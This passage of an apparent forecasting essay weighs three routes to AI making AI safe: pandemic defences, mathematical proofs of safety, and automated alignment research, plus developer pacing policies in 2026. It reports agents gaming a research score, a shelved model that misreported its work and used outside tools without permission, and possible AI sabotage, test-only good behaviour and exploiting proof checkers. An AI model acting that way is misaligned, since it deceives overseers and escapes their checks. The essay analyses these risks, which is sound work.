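These figures would justify raising the estimates if they appeared by the end of 2028:

| Measure | Latest figure | Level that would raise the estimate | Forecast affected |
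|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly additions to CISA's catalogue | 217 by 10 November 2026 | Fewer than 100 | Broad |
| Median time to patch an exploited flaw | 87 days | Under 14 days | Broad |
| Share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers have patched | 12% | 60% within six months of the report | Broad |
| Exploited flaws in edge devices and remote-access or management tools | 44% of the total | Half as many flaws as in 2026 | Broad |
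| Complete and correct AI patches for difficult flaws | Low | At least 90% | Both |
| Vulnerabilities fixed in a typical Firefox release | Almost 100 in Firefox 160 | Fewer than 20, with stronger models searching | Browsers |
| Chrome zero-days in a year | Six by 10 November 2026 | One or none | Browsers |

If Firefox releases still contain about 100 fixes each in 2028, new flaws are probably arriving about as fast as AI can find them, and the browser estimate should fall well below 40%.

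## Will AI make AI safe?

People who expect AI to make AI safe usually have one of three mechanisms in mind. AI could speed up defences against its own dangerous uses, engineers could prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, or AI could do the research that makes later AI safe. All three depend on institutions as well as technology. Developers must be willing to wait for results, people must be able to judge them, and every leading developer must adopt them before AI becomes too powerful to correct.

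### Defences against a pandemic

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants engineers to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. His essay "My techno-optimism" sets out the idea, and Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his idea d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means that defence should advance faster than attack, and "decentralised" means that people shouldn't have to trust one government or company to protect them.

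A pandemic is a good test of the idea, because AI could help someone design a virus. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines an outbreak in 2042. Monitoring of waste water and social media has stopped two earlier ones. A day after scientists sequence the new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and within weeks any modern hospital should be able to make a vaccine. Filters already clean most indoor air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and two months later the virus is gone.

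Air cleaning is the most attractive part of this plan. A filter or an ultraviolet lamp works on unidentified viruses, whoever made them, and protects everyone in the room without any effort on their part. Masks and home tests work only if people choose to use them each time.

Buterin gave rough numbers in July 2025, when he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin estimates that better air quality could cut transmission fourfold, telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. He thinks the combined 18-fold cut would stop even measles. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it point by point.

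That result assumes full coverage. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor *k* but reaches only a share *c* of it, the fraction of transmission left is:

1 − *c* + *c*/*k*

The table shows the product of this fraction across the three measures, assuming that each reaches the same share and that they work independently. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Without any measures, that average was about 3 for the original Covid virus and is about 15 for measles.

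| Share covered | Cut in transmission | New infections per case, early Covid | New infections per case, measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 1.04 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 0.41 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Filters covering half of transmission would almost stop a virus like early Covid, but measles would keep spreading even at 90%. Coverage would also be uneven, and the places without filters would probably include crowded homes and underfunded schools, where viruses spread easily.

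#### Who would install the filters?

A restaurant owner who installs air filters pays for the equipment and electricity, but most of the benefit goes to customers and the people they would otherwise have infected. These savings are external, like many of those from health records, so filters will probably spread slowly without government help. An office employer gains a little more because employees take fewer sick days. In 2023, ASHRAE, the American association of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but building owners have to follow it only where a local code or contract requires it.

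Buterin recognises that funding is a problem. He writes that avoiding central control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", and he has spent years designing ways to fund projects that benefit everyone. One of these, quadratic funding, tops up donations from a shared pool, favouring projects with many small donors. He reports that critics often say it becomes a popularity contest and neglects work that few people see. Investors have shown some interest, and according to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by his essay. These efforts help inventors, but a school still needs a budget for filters and somebody to replace them.

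He also suggests making owners legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. A similar rule for indoor air would be hard to apply, because people who fall ill can rarely show where they caught the virus.

Recent history is discouraging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, asked why, if defence is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. He added that even Covid had not led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic.

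#### Time and rivals

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that nobody will have time to rebuild the world's ventilation if AI that matches people at most work is three years away and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) follows three years later. His answer includes slowing AI down. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He calls these measures stopgaps, because within about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now.

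In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin says the defences can work only if the most powerful AI does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack all their defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo agrees that good preparation could foil a particular attack, but doubts that anyone trustworthy could prepare. He expects a few companies to absorb or outcompete the rest, and thinks a company that took the time to make its AI trustworthy would fall more than three months behind, which might be too far. Tom Davidson, another commenter, replied that a six-month lag seems fine when building physical infrastructure takes years. They disagree mainly about whether several developers will stay close together and how fast the leader can turn a software advantage into power over the physical world.

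Air-cleaning coverage is a better outcome measure for this forecast than deaths in the next pandemic, since there may be no pandemic before the deadline. One version of the forecast is that, by the end of 2035, half of the indoor space open to the public in the world's twenty largest cities will have air cleaning that cuts transmission fourfold. The equipment exists, but few owners have a reason to buy it, so a probability of 10% seems reasonable. Another pandemic, or laws requiring clean air, would raise it a lot.

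### Proving that an AI system is safe

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only sure way to control AI more capable than people. Their best argument is that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. An AI might persuade its users to trust a dangerous program, but a proof checker would still reject an invalid proof that the program is safe.

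David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, turned this into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The proof may also set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

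A simplified example is an AI that chooses insulin doses for a person with diabetes. The world model says that one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 3 mmol/L and that nothing else lowers it. The specification says that blood sugar must not fall below 4. If the current level is *g*, a guard program can cap the dose at (*g* − 4)/3 units. Blood sugar then can't fall below:

*g* − 3 × (*g* − 4)/3 = 4

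The proof covers every dose that the guard allows, however the AI chooses it. Nobody has to understand the AI, which is useful when it is a neural network with billions of parameters.

At a blood sugar level of 10, the guard allows two units of insulin. If the patient is more sensitive than the world model assumes and each unit lowers the level by 4, it falls to 2, which is dangerously low. The proof is still correct, but it relied on a world model that was wrong about this patient.

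#### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's central criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof about the physical world is only a proof about a model of it, and the threats that people fear most are too complicated to model. To prove that a strand of DNA is harmless, for example, a verifier would need a far better model of the human body than any biologists have, along with measurements that nobody can make. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that a particular machine matches the design or that nobody has tampered with it, so somebody has to keep inspecting the machine.

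Dalrymple and colleagues can accept much of this, because they define their guarantee relative to the world model and allow the model to include uncertainty. In the insulin example, an engineer could assume that a unit might lower blood sugar by as much as 5. The guard would then protect the sensitive patient, but at a level of 10 it would allow only 1.2 units instead of 2, which is too little for many other patients. Wider safety margins make a product less useful, and a customer may prefer a rival without them.

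Proving a narrower property is more promising. A proof that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list needs no model of the human body, although somebody still has to decide what goes on the list. Adoption then becomes the difficulty, because a customer who wants a dangerous sequence will look for a machine without the restriction.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Verifiers have improved greatly, as the 2026 proofs about open-source libraries and Signal show, and engineers can use the same methods to secure the computers that AI systems run on. Nobody appears to have built a world model good enough to prove that a leading AI system won't help cause a pandemic. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach. Specifications are at least as hard to write for a general-purpose assistant as for ordinary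 software.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, warned that an uncooperative superintelligent AI might supply verification tools that exploit errors in the proof checker, or tools that people would predictably misunderstand. Running several independent checkers would reduce the first danger. The second is harder to address because it involves the people who read the specification.

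This claim deserves a probability below 1% if it is read as a forecast that, by 2030, every leading developer will release models only with a proof that they can't cause mass deaths. A formally verified safeguard for one kind of machine is much more likely, with perhaps a 50% chance by then, but it would make only that kind of machine safer.

### AI that does the safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a person and run it on large amounts of computing power. This researcher would work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

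The plan has a good argument behind it. Skilled researchers are scarce, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model. Checking an idea is often easier than having it. Instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, people would only have to align a model about as capable as they are, which could then help align the next one.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised 20%. The deadline of July 2027 hasn't passed, so the technical forecast remains open, but the 20% commitment, an institutional precondition that OpenAI had stated publicly, failed within ten months.

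#### What automated researchers have done

Leike moved to Anthropic and worked on one of the clearest tests so far, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which the company published in April 2026. The problem was how to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The score measured how far training raised the strong model from its weak teacher's level (0%) to its own full ability (100%). Human researchers reached 23% after seven days. Nine Claude agents that shared their findings with each other reached 97%.

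The agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on one of Anthropic's production models. Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, for instance by skipping the weak teacher and choosing the most common answer. The researchers caught these tricks, but they had a numerical score and known right answers to check against. Many alignment problems have neither; for example, there is no agreed score for whether a model would behave well if it had the chance to take over a company's computers.

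Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models less tidy tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

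That preference is especially worrying because a plan to automate safety research will probably rely on models to review much of the work. However, Epoch's tasks were not alignment research, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. An auditor should treat these faults as a description of late 2026 that may soon be out of date.

#### Safety research has to finish first

AI also speeds up the work that makes AI more capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code is an imperfect measure of research, but the increase shows how much AI already contributes to building AI.

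Suppose safety research needs *S* more years at today's pace and dangerous capabilities are *C* years away. If AI speeds up safety research by a factor *a* and capability research by a factor *b*, safety research finishes first only if:

*S*/*a* < *C*/*b*

If safety research takes 15 years (*S*) and dangerous capabilities arrive in 5 (*C*), speeding up both tenfold cuts these times to 18 months and six months. The gap shrinks from ten years to one, but dangerous capabilities still arrive first. A general speed-up from AI therefore isn't enough. Developers have to direct more of it to safety or hold back capabilities.

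#### Could the AI sabotage the work?

An AI with aims of its own might deliberately do poor safety research. Davidson proposed a check for this when he and Kokotajlo discussed whether an AI could quietly avoid developing defences against itself. A company could ask the AI for its fifty best ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts suggested an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI to stop holding back.

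Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would act on such evidence. He points out that outside experts would recommend very different reforms for OpenAI from the ones it is carrying out, yet few people take the difference as proof of bad intentions. He thinks employees would likewise struggle to distinguish a treacherous AI from one with reasonable but different priorities. Davidson concedes that a company is unlikely to make this much effort, and that how much it would help is unclear.

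The check also needs human experts who can recognise an excellent idea. Lukas Finnveden, who took part in the same discussion, expects that once AI systems are capable enough, people will be unable to judge arguments about which systems are trustworthy. Some of the relevant facts may be available only to the AI, and a long argument can contain a mistake that nobody can find.

### What AI developers did in 2026

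All three plans need developers who are willing to wait, and several events in late 2026 tested this.

#### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where this might be unsafe. Both faults would be serious in an automated safety researcher, because people would have to rely on its reports.

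This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release, though Zeff calls it a rare case. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company wants development to be safe internally as well as for users. But OpenAI went straight on to developing models it expected to be more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited a few weeks.

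Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Axios did not say what share of employees have these doubts. But these employees can see both the models and the safety research, and their doubts suggest that the research isn't keeping up. Staff have also discussed keeping future models internal. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the company could still use a model it distrusts to build the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

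#### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to restrict that internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also set a speed limit, under which a company that builds a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The company could still use the model for safety research during the wait, which is the kind of head start that the race between *S* and *C* requires.

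Estimates of how much time this would add vary widely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models will come before it is too late to stop, and that capabilities won't improve during each wait. Six waits of 90 days would then add about 18 months, enough for safety research to finish first in the example above. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model of AI progress and estimated that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. In the example, safety research would still finish too late. Both estimates depend on guesses about how AI will develop, but Lifland's is more realistic in one respect, because companies would keep improving their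 models in other ways while they waited.

Anthropic's own commitments are smaller. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and will delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. He estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

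#### Why one company won't wait alone

Anthropic's safety policy shows why its voluntary wait is so short. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic changed this in the third version, explaining that the overall risk depends on several developers and is therefore a collective action problem. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but became more positive because of the new public risk reports, although these still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

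Electronic postage had the same problem. Häggström rejects Anthropic's reasoning on moral grounds, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whether or not others do. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires slowing progress for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement.

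Liability could give each company a separate reason to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that new laws should leave existing liability in place and that liability alone won't ensure safety. One reason it won't is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

A law also needs people who can apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for regulating advanced AI and found that the measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments were much less developed than the rest of the proposal, and most of them don't exist yet.

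| Condition | Pandemic defence | Proof of safety | Automated safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers wait | Needed if building the defences takes years | Needed until there is a proof | OpenAI gave up one release, and Anthropic will wait 14 days |
| People can judge the results | Fairly easy for air cleaning, harder for new vaccines | Easy for the proof, hard for the world model | Easy where there is a score, hard elsewhere |
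| Every leading developer adopts | Building owners and governments matter more | Needed, with no sign of it yet | Needed, with no law or treaty in force |
| Enough time | Probably a decade or more | Unknown | Doubtful if AI speeds up all research equally |

### Where the past cases may mislead

Earlier technologies had to wait for people to do institutional work, such as training smallpox vaccinators or negotiating anti-spam standards. AI might do some of this work itself. It can already write specifications and check patches, and it could help a small regulator examine thousands of pages of safety evidence. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. This would weaken the objection that defences take decades to spread, and is a reason to give past delays less weight.

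AI helps less with decisions that depend on authority or money. An AI could plan the ventilation of every school in a city in an afternoon, but the city would still have to approve the spending. A treaty between the United States and China requires both governments to want it, however good the draft. AI might make these decisions easier too, for example by making air filters so cheap that few people object to the cost.

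The other difference is that an AI system might adapt against its users, which makes past cases look too encouraging. Spammers adapted to filters and mosquitoes adapted to insecticide, but neither technology adapted against the people using it. An AI system might also behave well only while it is being tested. The smallpox programme could learn from its mistakes because outbreaks remained detectable to the people searching for them. If AI systems learn to hide their faults, developers may lose the clear measure that all three successful past cases had.

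### A probability for automated safety research

An auditor could state the third claim like this: by the end of 2030, AI-made research will give every leading developer a method of controlling AI more capable than people, and outside experts who have tried to break the method will agree that it works. It depends on four conditions, each estimated given the earlier ones:

1. AI can do the research that the problem needs: 0.6.
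2. People can tell sound results from unsound ones: 0.4.
3. Every leading developer adopts the method: 0.4.
4. All of this happens before AI becomes too capable to correct: 0.4.

The product is about 4%. These numbers are even rougher than the ones for software flaws. An optimist might choose 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, which give 24%, and a pessimist might choose 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which give 0.3%. No past project is similar enough to provide a good base rate, so the range is more informative than any single figure.

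If this forecast has a 4% chance of coming true, the other 96% includes outcomes that aren't disasters. Governments might slow AI down for longer, human researchers might solve the problem, or AI systems might turn out to be easier to control than many experts fear. The forecast would also fail if the method worked but one leading developer refused to use it.

The product would rise to nearly 10% if any condition other than the first were certain, but only to about 6% if the first were. The second is probably the easiest to study. Researchers could plant serious errors in AI-written safety papers and count how many the reviewers find with and without help from other models. If reviewers caught nine out of ten by the end of 2027, including errors an AI had tried to hide, the second estimate should rise well above 0.4. The best sign for the third and fourth conditions would be a waiting period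 that binds every leading American developer by the end of 2028, together with an agreement that covers China.
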